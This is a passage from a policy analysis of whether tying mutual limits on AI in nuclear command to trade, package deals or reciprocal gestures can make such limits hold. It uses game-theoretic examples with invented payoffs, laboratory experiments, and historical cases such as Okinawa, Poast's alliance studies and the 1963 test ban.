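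Linking two issues can sometimes create enforcement that neither had before. Spagnolo (1999), in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, finds that this happens when the issues are substitutes, whereas Limão requires the policies to be complements. The results are more similar than these terms suggest, because Limão's complements are tariffs and pollution taxes, and cooperation means lowering tariffs and raising pollution taxes. In both models, a state gains less by cheating on both issues at once than the combined gains from cheating on each separately.

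AI in nuclear command seems independent of trade in cars or soybeans, so linking the two would only shift enforcement from one to the other. Advanced chips might be an exception, because a state that lost access to them could gain less from military AI. But a warning program may need few such chips.

### Hidden breaches

So far, each state has discovered a breach at once. A state can hardly hide a tariff, but it can hide software in a warning centre, so the more likely breach is to cheat secretly on AI while trading as usual. That earns an extra 2 per period. If the rival finds out, which happens with probability q in each period, the cheating state drops from 9 per period to 2. The threat deters it if

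7δq/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or q ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(7δ).

At δ = 0.4, q must be at least 0.43. Without the link, the state would lose only 2 per period after discovery, and q would have to be at least 1.5, which is impossible because q is a probability.

A heavy penalty thus makes up for only some weakness in intelligence. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent per period, a government keeps the linked promise only if its δ is at least 0.74, compared with 0.91 without the link. At the same chance of discovery, deterring a government with δ = 0.4 would require a trade loss of 28 per period instead of 5. Few trading relationships are valuable enough to provide that penalty, and if discovery is impossible, no threatened loss of trade can deter a breach.

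### When trade collapses for other reasons

Trade can also break down because of a financial crisis, a change of government or a quarrel over territory. Suppose this happens with probability 0.1 in each period, and that AI restraint ends with it. The linked promise then lasts 10 periods on average. The risk weakens deterrence even before trade collapses, because a state has less reason to protect a relationship that may soon end. Each future period now counts for 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of the one before, instead of 0.4, and the required q rises to about 0.51. If the probability of collapse were above 0.25, each period would count for less than 0.3 of the one before, and a state would gain from even an open breach.

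At δ = 0.4 the link is still worth having, because there would be no restraint without it. But at δ = 0.6, restraint would last without the link if each state would soon notice a breach. Linking restraint to trade then only adds risk, because any quarrel that ended trade would end restraint too, and restraint would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods.

Linkage therefore helps a promise that would fail on its own but endangers one that would hold anyway. Secrecy affects which promises hold on their own. At δ = 0.6, AI restraint needs no support if q is at least two-thirds. If q is only 0.3, it fails alone but holds with the link, even allowing for the risk to trade. Most governments do not want to let machines launch nuclear weapons, so their promise not to do so can hold on its own, and tying it to trade would add danger without adding protection. Limits on decision support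 are a better candidate for linkage, although breaches of those limits are also the hardest to discover.

States could try to limit the danger by agreeing to end trade after an AI breach but to keep AI restraint in place if trade collapses. This would work at δ = 0.6 with good intelligence, but not at δ = 0.4, because once trade has collapsed the rival has nothing left to withhold.

Long, Richardson and Stähler (2019), in *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements*, reach a similar conclusion from a model in which nobody cheats, but countries may leave agreements that turn out badly for them. Each country learns privately whether an agreement has become good or bad for it. If two agreements are linked, it must leave both or neither. Linking prevents some departures, because a country may stay in a bad agreement to keep a good one. But that country is then stuck with an agreement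 that hurts it, and if it leaves instead, the good agreement ends along with the bad one.

Which effect is larger depends on how uncertain the future is. Suppose a good outcome is worth 3 to a country and a bad one −2. If every outcome has a 90 per cent chance of being good, linking the agreements raises their expected value to each country slightly, from 4.86 to 4.95. If the chance is 50 per cent, linking halves that value, from 1.5 to 0.75. Long and colleagues also advise against linking an agreement that is likely to succeed with one that is not, such as a reliable launch promise with a volatile trade relationship. Their model assumes that the countries' outcomes are independent. *Take one or more at a time?* (Stähler and Vaaßen, 2025) finds that common shocks strengthen the case for separate agreements.

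### Whether a state would give up valuable trade

The threat to end trade works only if the other state believes it. In the example, a state that discovers an AI breach could drop its own AI restraint and keep trading, for a total of 7 per period. If it also ended trade, it would get 2. That further loss of 5 per period is more than twice what it loses from the end of AI restraint. Its rival would soon offer to resume trade, and both would gain by agreeing. Limão concedes in a note that governments may not carry out such a threat. Allowing for renegotiation would typically reduce the cooperation they could sustain, though Limão does not expect it to change the main results.

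A shorter punishment is easier to believe. Suppose the injured state suspended trade for only one period, but AI restraint ended permanently. At δ = 0.4 this would still deter an open breach, since a state that cheated on both issues would gain 3 and lose about 3.33. To deter a hidden breach, however, q would have to be at least 0.6 instead of 0.43, so this threat would require better intelligence.

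In laboratory experiments, people link issues less reliably than the theory assumes. Montez and colleagues had 436 students in Lausanne play two repeated prisoner's dilemmas side by side, one with a small temptation to cheat and one with a large temptation. Some played both games with the same partner, and others had a different partner in each. In one version, the games had a 50 per cent chance of continuing after each round from the third onwards. In theory, sustaining cooperation in the high-temptation game requires a chance of at least 52 per cent with separate partners, but only 38 per cent with the same partner in both games. Only students with a single partner should therefore have cooperated in that game, but the two groups' cooperation rates were statistically indistinguishable.

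Having a single partner did change how the students responded to cheating. Among students who had cooperated in both games and were then cheated in one, 25 per cent of those with a single partner retaliated in both, compared with 15 per cent of those with two partners. Complete forgiveness was also more common with a single partner, at 30 per cent compared with 17. More single-partner pairs ended up cooperating in both games, and more ended up cooperating in neither. In a second experiment, 128 people saw the result of the harder game before they played the easier one, so they could retaliate within the same round. They also linked the games, but overall cooperation again did not rise.

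A later experiment is more relevant to promises that neither side wants to break. In *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2025) paired a prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt, which has the same structure as the earlier game in which only suspicion could undo the promise. Playing both games with the same partner sometimes reduced cooperation in both. Many people punished a breach only in the game where it occurred, which was too little to deter it. Occasional retaliation across games then destabilised the stag hunt as well.

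Linkage does better in computer simulations. In *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, Donahue, Hauser and colleagues (2020) let strategies spread by imitation through a population of 50 simulated players. When players could link two games, cooperation rose from 37.5 to 64.4 per cent in the less valuable game and from 74.1 to 87.2 per cent in the more valuable one. The successful strategies responded to cheating in either game by cooperating less in both. But they emerged through long trial and error in which players who failed lost only points, and nuclear rivals will have few chances to learn how the other reacts. Governments can, however, announce a link and explain it beforehand, which may make them better at linking issues than students choosing between options labelled A and B.

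Evidence from outside the laboratory is hard to interpret. Studies of airlines, hotels, banks and cement makers are consistent with firms competing less when they meet in many markets, but Montez and colleagues caution that the effect of the contact itself is difficult to isolate. *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013) found that no earlier work had directly and systematically tested whether linkage keeps states committed to an agreement.

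### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Trade policy offers precedents for retaliating on a different issue. Limão notes that the World Trade Organization authorised Ecuador to ignore its intellectual property obligations towards the European Union in retaliation for European policy on bananas. According to Conconi, the European Union can withdraw trade preferences from developing countries that violate two specific conventions on forced labour. Both cases rest on written obligations, and in Ecuador's case an outside body approved the retaliation. For AI in nuclear command, there is no agreed definition of human control and no body to rule on complaints.

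Suppose one state installs software that ranks response options, believing it has promised only to keep the launch decision for humans. Its rival considers this a breach and closes its market. The first state sees the closure as an unprovoked breach of the trade agreement, so it abandons restraint on both issues. The misunderstanding makes each state lose 7 per period, rather than the 2 it would have lost if the issues were not linked. A government looking for an excuse to protect its own industries could also allege a breach, knowing the accused state could not disprove it without opening its command system to inspectors.

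False alarms spread in the same way. In an example from Thomas, two firms each watch two markets, and each market has a one-in-four chance of a fall in demand that looks like cheating. The firms respond by ending cooperation for good. If they treat the markets separately, cooperation survives in both with probability 9/16, in only one with probability 6/16, and in neither with probability 1/16. If a bad sign in either market ends cooperation in both, the chance that it survives in both is still 9/16, but the chance that it survives in neither rises to 7/16, because a failure in one market now always ends cooperation in the other.

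Thomas finds that firms can earn higher profits by responding mildly to one bad sign and severely to two, but only if the markets are noisy enough. Linking a market where firms see everything to one where they do not may add nothing. Trade and AI are close to this case, since states can see each other's tariffs but not each other's software. The trade example above has a more hopeful result because it includes hidden breaches but no false alarms.

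An international body might help by ruling on complaints. Anesi and Facchini's *Coercive Trade Policy* starts from evidence that trade threats win concessions more often when a state acts through an international organisation than when it acts alone. In their model, a state acting alone demands so much that its target refuses, and a trade war follows. But such a body would need evidence about what the software in a command system does, and nuclear states have strong reasons to withhold it.

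### Who would carry out the threat

The calculations treat each government as a single decision-maker. Donahue and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with two companies that compete in two regions, where independent subunits manage each market and respond only to what happens there. Many governments resemble these companies. A trade ministry that suspended imports over an alleged breach involving a warning system would face angry importers and exporters, while the defence ministry got the benefit. The trade ministry would therefore have reason to delay or to question the intelligence. Domestic producers who compete with imports would support the suspension whether or not the breach had happened.

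Trade law would not necessarily stop a determined leader from restricting trade with a rival suspected of breaking the AI promise. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, as Conconi describes it, lets a government restrict trade when it considers this necessary for its essential security interests, in war or another international emergency. A leader could invoke the article, but would first have to overrule the officials responsible for trade.

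A government could also delegate policy to people whose aims differ from its own, which Spagnolo argues can make its threats more credible. An agency that cared a great deal about nuclear risk and little about export earnings would be more willing to suspend trade, and a rival would know it. But the agency would also be harder to restrain after a false alarm.

Voters can also make a threat to punish a breach easier to believe. Lohmann (1997), in *Linkage Politics*, models governments that play one game at home and another abroad, where a breach in either can trigger a breakdown in the other. A leader who has promised voters to punish a rival's breach may lose their support by backing down. But a domestic dispute can then end cooperation abroad, and Lohmann identifies conditions under which governments do better to keep the two games separate.

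## Package deals: buying restraint with concessions elsewhere

A government that wants restraint from a rival can offer it something new instead of threatening to take away what it already has. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known linkages looked like attempts by countries that were strong on one issue to extend their bargaining power to other issues. They added a second reason for linking issues, drawn from the economics of exchange. Two governments can both gain if each gives way on the issue it cares about less.

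### Two issues that fail alone

Suppose two nuclear-armed states discuss a mutual limit on software that proposes responses to an attack. State A wants the limit. State B fears a first strike and values the software's speed, so it would lose slightly from the limit even if A were bound by it too. B also wants better access to A's market, which A's manufacturers oppose. The table shows each state's gain or loss per period compared with no deal, again using invented numbers.

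| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on AI response software | +4 | −1 |
| Wider access to A's market | −2 | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

B would reject the limit by itself, and A would reject the trade concession by itself. Both would accept the package.

The obstacle can also lie inside one of the governments. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) models a president who proposes policies that Congress and a foreign government can each veto. Each policy falls on a scale from 0, which the foreign government prefers, to 1, which Congress prefers, with the president at 0.5. If policy on one issue stands at 0.75, Congress will block a move to 0.5. If policy on another stands at 0.25, the foreign government will block the same move. But both will accept a package that moves the two policies to 0.5, because it reduces each side's distance from its ideal outcome from about 0.79 to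 0.71. The result depends on measuring distance in a straight line across both issues, which makes a large loss on one issue and a small loss on the other worse than two moderate losses. If Congress added up its losses instead, it would be indifferent to the package.

Governments seldom know how much a rival values each issue, and the rival has reason to exaggerate. In the bargaining model in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024), statements alone convey no information when states bargain over only one issue. With two issues, a state can sometimes show credibly which matters more to it, because stressing one means admitting that it cares less about the other. *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies* (McKibben 2008) also associates cooperative bargaining with states ranking the linked issues differently. If Washington and Beijing both ranked market access above AI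 in nuclear command, or both ranked it below, they would have less to exchange.

Adding issues can also wreck a deal. Sebenius argues in *Negotiation arithmetic* (1983) that a new issue may create room for agreement, shift the gains to one side or eliminate existing room for agreement. If B insisted on settling a territorial dispute on terms worth −5 to A, A would end up 3 worse off and refuse the whole package. The Soviet Union abandoned a trade agreement in 1975 after the US Congress added a condition on emigration through the Jackson-Vanik amendment.

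Scholars disagree about whether the issues in a package need anything in common. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, traced linkage to new knowledge and new goals, which lead governments to redefine what an issue includes. Haas called the package in the Law of the Sea negotiations "premature" because ocean resources were a "very heterogeneous group of concerns". *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post that quotes the passage, rejects that judgement. By Haas's reasoning, governments could link AI in nuclear command more naturally to chip exports than to soybeans. Musgrave sees no need for such a connection and points to a bargain between the United States and Japan over textiles and Okinawa. But one concession in a package must depend on another, so leaders who discuss many subjects at one meeting, as the American and Chinese presidents did in 2026, have not necessarily exchanged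 anything.

### Why a cheap deal is hard to keep

Signing the package does not remove B's temptation to go on using the software in secret. By doing so, B would gain 3 per period instead of 2 until A found out and ended the deal. With the discount factor δ and the chance of discovery q used earlier, B keeps the deal only if

q ≥ c(1 − δ)/(gδ),

where c is what restraint costs B and g is B's net gain from the package. Here c is 1 and g is 2, so at δ = 0.4 the chance of discovery must be at least 0.75. If A bargained the trade concession down until it was worth only 2 to B, g would fall to 1 and q would have to be 1.5, which is impossible. A concession worth 6 to B would lower the requirement to 0.3. A buyer who beats the price down to the seller's minimum thus gets a promise that the seller has little reason to keep.

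Timing matters for the same reason. If A made all its concessions in advance, B would lose nothing by cheating afterwards. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* argues more generally that the party that moves first in a sequential exchange risks exploitation and has to trust the other.

The Okinawa bargain shows how much can go wrong even between allies. At a summit in November 1969, as Musgrave recounts, Richard Nixon agreed to return Okinawa to Japan, and Prime Minister Eisaku Sato secretly promised to restrain Japanese textile exports. Sato tried to keep the promise but met opposition at home. Nixon had not yet handed over the island, so the White House could keep the two issues linked. It threatened tariffs and reminded Sato that southern senators could block the Okinawa agreement. Japan signed the textile limits on 15 October 1971, the deadline Nixon had set, and the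 Senate approved the return of Okinawa on 10 November. The exchange took almost two years, even though American officials could count every shipment of cloth.

### Evidence from European alliances

Poast had found no earlier systematic test of linkage when he carried one out on military alliances in *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012). He combined a database of alliance treaties with failed negotiations that he found in diplomatic histories, because successful negotiations alone could not show whether an offer of trade had made agreement more likely. He then used matching to compare negotiations that included such an offer with negotiations that did not but were similar in features such as the size of the armies, whether the states were neighbours and whether a major war was near.

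Poast estimates that between 1860 and 1945, an offer of trade cooperation raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. Historians may not have recorded some offers made in talks that failed, which would make such offers look more effective than they were. After allowing for this, he put the effect at no more than 23 points.

His data cover 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 181 ended in an alliance. Only 20 included an economic offer, 12 of them trade and 8 aid. Among the 12 negotiations with trade offers, a difference of 36 points amounts to about four alliances, so a few misjudged cases could change the estimate considerably. Some offers failed. In 1877 Benjamin Disraeli, the British prime minister, asked Austria-Hungary how much money it wanted for an alliance against Russia, but he did not get the alliance.

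A concession works only if the other side wants it. Before 1860, offers of trade lowered the chance of agreement by 51 points, although the sample is very small. Poast had expected them not to help in this period. Until Britain and France signed the first major European free-trade treaty in 1860, many people abroad suspected that free trade mainly served British interests. Musgrave similarly argues that Canada gave the Nixon administration no trade concessions because Washington had no security benefit it could withhold. A government trying to become self-sufficient would give up little for access to a rival's market.

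Poast also studied whether states kept their promises. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) examines buffer states, which lie between two hostile rivals and are dangerous to defend. Compared with buffer states in other alliances, those whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies and fewer attacks by third parties, and they avoided invasion and occupation more often. Poast argues that if trade provisions help in such a hard case, they should help in nearly any context. That is a large inference, and the trade might not have caused the defence even in these cases. An ally might both trade with a buffer state and defend it because it considers the state important.

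The economic promises in such treaties do seem to have been accompanied by more trade. Long and Leeds (2006), in *Trading for Security*, found that in Europe before the Second World War, allies whose treaties promised economic cooperation traded more with each other than non-allies did. Trade between other allies was statistically no different from trade between non-allies. Long and Leeds did not test whether trade kept the allies loyal.

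Later work raises two doubts about how much the offers achieved. *Trade and Asymmetric Alliances* finds that existing trade makes major powers more likely to form alliances with minor ones and less likely to let them lapse. A trade clause may therefore reflect a relationship that the states already had good reason to protect. In a later book, *Arguing About Alliances* (discussed in H-Diplo/ISSF *Roundtable XII-7*), Poast himself attributes success mainly to whether the states' war plans are compatible and whether they have attractive alternatives to an alliance. The equivalent for AI would be whether each military can do without the software, which a trade offer does not change.

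Domestic politics also limits what a government can offer. Davis (2008), in *Linkage Diplomacy*, studied the alliance between Britain and Japan from 1902 to 1923. Britain gave Japan favourable economic treatment to strengthen the alliance, but competition between the two economies made one-sided concessions difficult. In tariff talks, where business groups had more influence, negotiators instead used the alliance as leverage for economic gains. Musgrave reanalyses the case and finds linkage only in the renegotiation of 1907 to 1911. In the early years, either strategic or economic reasons alone would have led both countries to cooperate, so neither had to offer concessions to win the other's agreement. Most nuclear-armed states likewise have their own reasons to restrain the use of AI in launch decisions, without concessions from others.

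### Allies and rivals

Rivals who limit AI in nuclear command give up a possible advantage over each other. Each may also fear that any concession it offers in exchange will strengthen an opponent, whereas allies want each other to be strong, at least against a common enemy. The concession a rival most wants, such as access to advanced chips, could be the one that most improves its military AI.

Trade figures suggest that the link between security promises and trade depends on the type of promise. *Defense Pacts and International Trade* compares major powers between 1885 and 1990. States that had promised to defend each other traded more than non-allies, but states that had promised only neutrality, non-aggression or consultation did not. A promise to limit AI in nuclear command is closer to a non-aggression pact than to a defence pact.

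Breaches also differ in how visible they are. An ally that stays out of a war it promised to join breaks its promise in public, so we can learn little from the buffer-state results about promises that a state can break in secret.

Governments also choose when to make offers. Trade offers will look more effective than they are if governments make them mainly when a deal is already close, and less effective if governments save them for deadlocked talks. Matching can correct only for differences that researchers can measure, and they can rarely tell from the records how badly a foreign minister wanted an agreement.

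Talks on Iran's nuclear programme are closer to the AI case, because the parties were adversaries and the subject was a possible weapon. According to a negotiation analysis summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, Iran's leaders probably preferred no deal to any likely agreement until at least the autumn of 2012, and better negotiating tactics could not change that. The analysis recommended making a deal more valuable to Iran and the absence of a deal much worse. Iran did accept limits in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, but inspectors could count its centrifuges. With AI in nuclear command, making the absence of a deal worse could backfire, because pressure that makes a government fear for its survival also gives it more reason to automate.

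### Whether trade makes war less likely

Trade might support restraint even if no state offers it as a concession. If trade lowers the risk of war, states may also fear a first strike less and so be less tempted to automate nuclear command.

Economists have struggled to measure the effect of trade on war, because friendly states both trade more and fight less. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect using trade growth caused by better air transport, which had little to do with politics, between 1962 and 2014. Cheaper flights increased trade most between countries whose sea routes were long and roundabout. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which shares an author with the paper, gives the example of Lithuania and Iraq, 14,000 kilometres apart by sea but less than 3,000 by air. Germany and Norway, with a short sea route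 between them, gained little. Doubling trade reduced the probability of militarised conflict between two countries by roughly 30 per cent, for example from 1 per cent a year to 0.7 per cent. An analysis of the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Europe and East Asia, led to the same conclusion.

Realists, who stress power and security in international politics, reply that dependence gives one state leverage over another. CSIS accepts this for particular goods, citing Europe's reliance on Russian gas before 2022 and China's controls on rare earths. Some economists add that a country with many trading partners loses less by fighting any one of them, so general growth in trade could make some wars between two countries more likely.

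Hostility also reduces trade. Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, estimate that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of bilateral trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China. Military conflict and trade disputes had large effects on trade, and retaliation added to the losses over several months, but ordinary diplomatic friction had no effect. Trade concessions are therefore likely to be least available in exchange for restraint when a rivalry is most dangerous.

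The finding on air transport is good evidence that trade lowers the average risk of conflict. It is much weaker evidence about AI in nuclear command, because the average covers many pairs of countries without nuclear weapons, and a military can prepare for a first strike that its government considers unlikely.

### Demands for more

A state that has received one concession for restraint may ask for another. In the example, A gains 2 per period from the package, so B could threaten to restart its software and demand further concessions worth almost 2 per period to A, and A would still prefer to keep the deal.

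A state might even start a dangerous AI program so that a rival will pay to stop it. Suppose the program costs 4 to start and has no military value, but a rival might pay 2 per period to end it. With a discount factor of δ = 0.8, those payments are worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10, so starting the program is profitable if the chance of a buyout is above 40 per cent. Software suits this scheme because a state can keep a copy of a program it has agreed to give up, whereas missiles can be destroyed in front of inspectors. A state can also bluff about having a program at all.

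The Nixon administration worried about setting such precedents. Musgrave writes that it believed it could restrict Japanese textiles by itself but held back because it expected other industries to demand protection too. Japanese officials had resisted tying textiles to Okinawa because they feared that any linkage would weaken their bargaining position. These examples concern trade disputes, so they show only that governments anticipate further demands, not how often offering concessions for military restraint leads to them.

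A can protect itself by making its concessions in stages and stopping if B breaches the deal or demands more. B would then risk its own gain of 2 per period whenever it asked for more. But A would also lose 2, so it might give in. A has more reason to refuse if other states are watching, because a larger concession to one nuclear-armed state would encourage the others to ask for the same.

If A's concession is to open its market in a way that benefits its own consumers, it loses little if B was bluffing. Mutual limits also help, because A then has to compensate B only for what B gives up beyond what A does. To trade away its program, B also has to reveal something about it, from which A can learn what to look for and perhaps how to counter it.

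Offering a state concessions to keep machines from launching its nuclear weapons makes less sense. Few governments could credibly threaten to hand that decision to machines, so a rival can reasonably refuse to offer anything. A state that automates to frighten its enemies might mean the threat, but concessions would reward it for making one. Other governments would also have reason to think they could demand concessions for a promise they now keep without any.

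## Whether cooperation elsewhere builds trust and working channels

Cooperation on one issue may support restraint on another even if no government threatens to end that cooperation or offers it in exchange for restraint. It may persuade a rival that a state keeps its word, or start a series of reciprocal gestures that eventually extends to nuclear command. It may also bring together officers, scientists and engineers who can still reach each other when their leaders are not speaking. Claims about trust and claims about contact need separate evidence, because governments can talk every day to rivals they distrust.

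### What profitable cooperation reveals

A trustworthy state here means one that would rather keep a mutual restraint than exploit it. A rival's estimate of the chance that a state is trustworthy matters most in the game described earlier where only suspicion can undermine mutual restraint. In that game, a state holds back if it thinks the chance of a breach is below one half.

Bayes' rule shows how evidence should change that estimate. Let t be the estimate beforehand, a the probability that a trustworthy state would act as the rival has acted, and b the probability that an untrustworthy one would. The new estimate is

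ta / [ta + (1 − t)b].

Suppose a rival is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and it opens a profitable trade that a trustworthy state would pursue with probability 0.9 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.8. The probability that the rival is trustworthy rises only to 0.45/0.85, or 0.53, because both kinds of state want the money. If the rival instead makes a gesture that requires a sacrifice, which a trustworthy state would make with probability 0.6 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.1, the probability rises to 0.30/0.35, or 0.86. It would take sixteen independent trade decisions to provide as much evidence as that one gesture. Decisions to trade year after year for the same profit are not independent, so the later ones add little evidence to the first.

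If the rival refused the profitable trade, trust would fall to 0.33, so a collapse of trade lowers trust much more than its continuation raises it. If the rival failed to make the costly gesture, which happens 65 per cent of the time in this example, trust would fall to 0.31. The average of trust with and without the gesture, weighted by the probability of each, is the original 0.5. A government that waits for costly gestures will learn more about its rival, but it should not expect to become more trusting on average.

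### Why cost alone proves nothing

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that costly signals can reassure only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The earlier payoffs illustrate why this condition can be hard to meet, since a reassuring gesture can be worth more to a state that plans to cheat. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to either kind of state, and a period without any restraint is worth 1. A lone breach is worth 2 to a trustworthy state and 5 to an untrustworthy one. A gesture that would persuade the rival to hold back for one period is therefore worth 2 to a trustworthy state (3 minus 1) and 4 to a state that plans to cheat (5 minus 1).

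If either kind of state would lose 1.5 by making a gesture, the gesture would therefore prove nothing, since both would make it. If either would lose 3, only the untrustworthy state would make it. A gesture is convincing only if a trustworthy state would lose less than 2 by making it and an untrustworthy one more than 4. Giving up forces suited to attack comes close to meeting this condition, because a state that intends to attack loses much more by it. Kydd applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that he would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts, although their participants were not risking a war.

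Deleting a program from a warning centre would be a poor signal by this standard, since a state that cheated could keep a copy. Withdrawing missiles that can reach a rival's capital within minutes would be a better one, because a state planning a first strike would lose more by doing so. The withdrawal would also reduce the fear that tempts the rival to automate.

### Reputations that stay on one issue

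The Bayes example assumes that conduct on trade is evidence about conduct on AI. Downs and Jones (2002) dispute this in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*. They imagine a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then fails to build a simple website. Someone who had just met him might decide he was unreliable and cancel a plan to let him look after the house. A neighbour who had known him since childhood would conclude only that he overrated his programming. States have long histories with one another, so they too can draw narrow conclusions.

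In their theory, a breach should lower expectations only for agreements that meet two conditions. They must become harder or easier to keep for reasons similar to those that affected the broken agreement, and the state must value them no more than the one it broke. A recession makes tariffs tempting, whereas better enemy sensors make automation tempting, so years of open markets are weak evidence of what a government will do in nuclear command. The second condition is more reassuring, because a state that abandons a minor fishing treaty may still keep a promise that protects it from accidental nuclear war.

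Downs and Jones also explain how to tell lost trust from punishment. A government that doubts a rival's reliability reduces cooperation where another breach would most hurt its own interests, while a government that wants to punish a rival reduces cooperation where the rival would suffer most. For example, the United States threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of China's human rights record, but did not threaten to exclude it from environmental or arms agreements. The United States was applying pressure and had not concluded that China would break every promise.

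*Scorecard Diplomacy and Reputation* argues that defining reputation as reliability is too narrow because it leaves out a state's standing as an honourable member of the international community. A government might keep an unimportant promise because it dislikes public disgrace, even if nobody would trust it less on other issues for breaking that promise.

In experiments, a country's reputation for keeping agreements on one issue carries over to others, but more weakly. In 2016, 1,098 Americans read that South Korea had either kept or broken a treaty on prisoners of war. Those who read about a breach rated its chance of keeping a new agreement to protect historical artefacts in wartime 23.3 points lower. They also thought South Korea about 15 points more likely to keep a tariff agreement than a new treaty on prisoners, though some of that gap may reflect a general belief that tariff agreements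 are easier to keep. In a parallel survey, 1,000 South Koreans expected Americans to show about as much distrust on tariffs as on artefacts, so people may overestimate how much a breach harms a country's reputation on other issues. That mistake could itself encourage countries to keep their promises. Americans may also forgive South Korea more readily because it is an ally.

In *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus found spillover even from domestic to international politics. Respondents used a leader's choices at home to predict whether the leader would stand firm in an international crisis. The effect was larger when the domestic choice involved costs similar to those of a crisis and when the issue was prominent. Their experiment concerned resolve, and a leader known for resolve does not necessarily keep agreements. But the larger effect when costs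 were similar fits the first of Downs and Jones's conditions.

Evidence from real treaties suggests that a state's reputation carries over from one agreement to others, but only among the states that were party to the first. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, 2023) examines 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which one state left a multilateral treaty while the others stayed. It matches the remaining members with similar non-members that had cooperated with the departing state to about the same degree. Over the seven years from the exit, members joined 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the departing state relative to non-members. For a typical treaty with 25 members, this meant about 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. Non-members also knew about the exit but did not change their behaviour. Schmidt concludes that direct experience of a broken commitment damages relations, and that this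 experience matters more than the information the exit conveys.

Leaving a treaty damaged cooperation on other issues mainly when the treaty concerned economics or security, where exits directly harm the remaining members. However, only nine of the exits were from security treaties, and the effect was weaker when Schmidt excluded treaties that covered several areas. In 1966, for example, France left a NATO agreement on the status of forces. President Lyndon Johnson told officials to avoid reprisals, but senior American and West German negotiators sought harsher terms from France. NATO members joined fewer multilateral agreements with France until 1970, and the rate had recovered by 1972.

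These results suggest that a trade war threatens an AI promise more than the theory of separate reputations implies, because the states in the trade war are the ones that must keep the promise. The results do not show that more trade would strengthen the promise. Schmidt measured the harm from open and lawful withdrawals, and a government may not gain as much trust by joining a treaty as it loses by withdrawing from one.

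### The exchanges of 1963

If one large gesture is too risky, two rivals could start with small ones. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed this in 1962, calling it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), one side takes a conciliatory step without waiting for a bargain. The step must be small and reversible enough not to endanger the first side's security, but clear enough to show the rival that something has changed. If the rival responds with a comparable step, the first side takes a bigger one. If not, the first side can reverse course with little harm.

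The best-known example is John F. Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June 1963, in which he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet government broadcast the whole speech in translation and allowed its press to reprint it, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On 2 July Nikita Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States signed the treaty on 5 August. The Belfer Center also lists reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, production of nuclear weapons material and troops in Central Europe, and judges that the approach worked.

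The evidence that Kennedy's gesture was the cause is weaker than this sequence suggests. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* traces the movement back to December 1962, when Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections. By the time of the speech he had also agreed to receive senior Western negotiators in Moscow, and Kennedy was announcing their visit. Kennedy gave up little with the gesture, since neither country had tested in the atmosphere since 1962. Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, and the Arms Control Association describes how a limited ban avoided the issue, so growing trust did not settle the dispute over inspections. The powers went on testing underground for about three more decades.

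Moscow's quarrel with Beijing also gave it a motive unconnected with the speech. The National Security Archive (2003) notes that the treaty deepened this split. Scholars have often argued that Kennedy pursued the ban partly to drive the two communist powers apart, but Wang (2020) argues that his administration was more interested in exploiting the split than in making it worse. On either account, better relations between Washington and Moscow came at the expense of relations with China, which tested its first nuclear weapon soon afterwards, in October 1964.

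Reciprocal gestures cannot produce an agreement that one side does not want. In May 1955 the Soviet and American governments were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty but never concluded it. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, uses declassified documents to show that Washington did not want an agreement at the time. The two states were therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, and no pattern of reciprocal steps would have led them to a deal.

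Even successful exchanges can lose political support. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the 1963 gestures, thought they stalled that autumn partly because they had succeeded too well. Public hopes were high, West Germany objected more and more bitterly, and the administration did not seem to want further accommodation as an election year approached.

GRIT has a deeper weakness as a way to build trust, because its steps have to be small to be safe, and an untrustworthy state can copy small steps without giving up much. Bidgood, who favours reviving the method between the United States and Russia, acknowledges Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in it ensures good faith once the stakes rise. Downs and Jones describe a model in which a player behaves well while little is at stake, then exploits its good reputation when it can gain more by cheating. If every untrustworthy state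 did this, other states could not use the exchanges before the decisive step to tell it from a trustworthy one.

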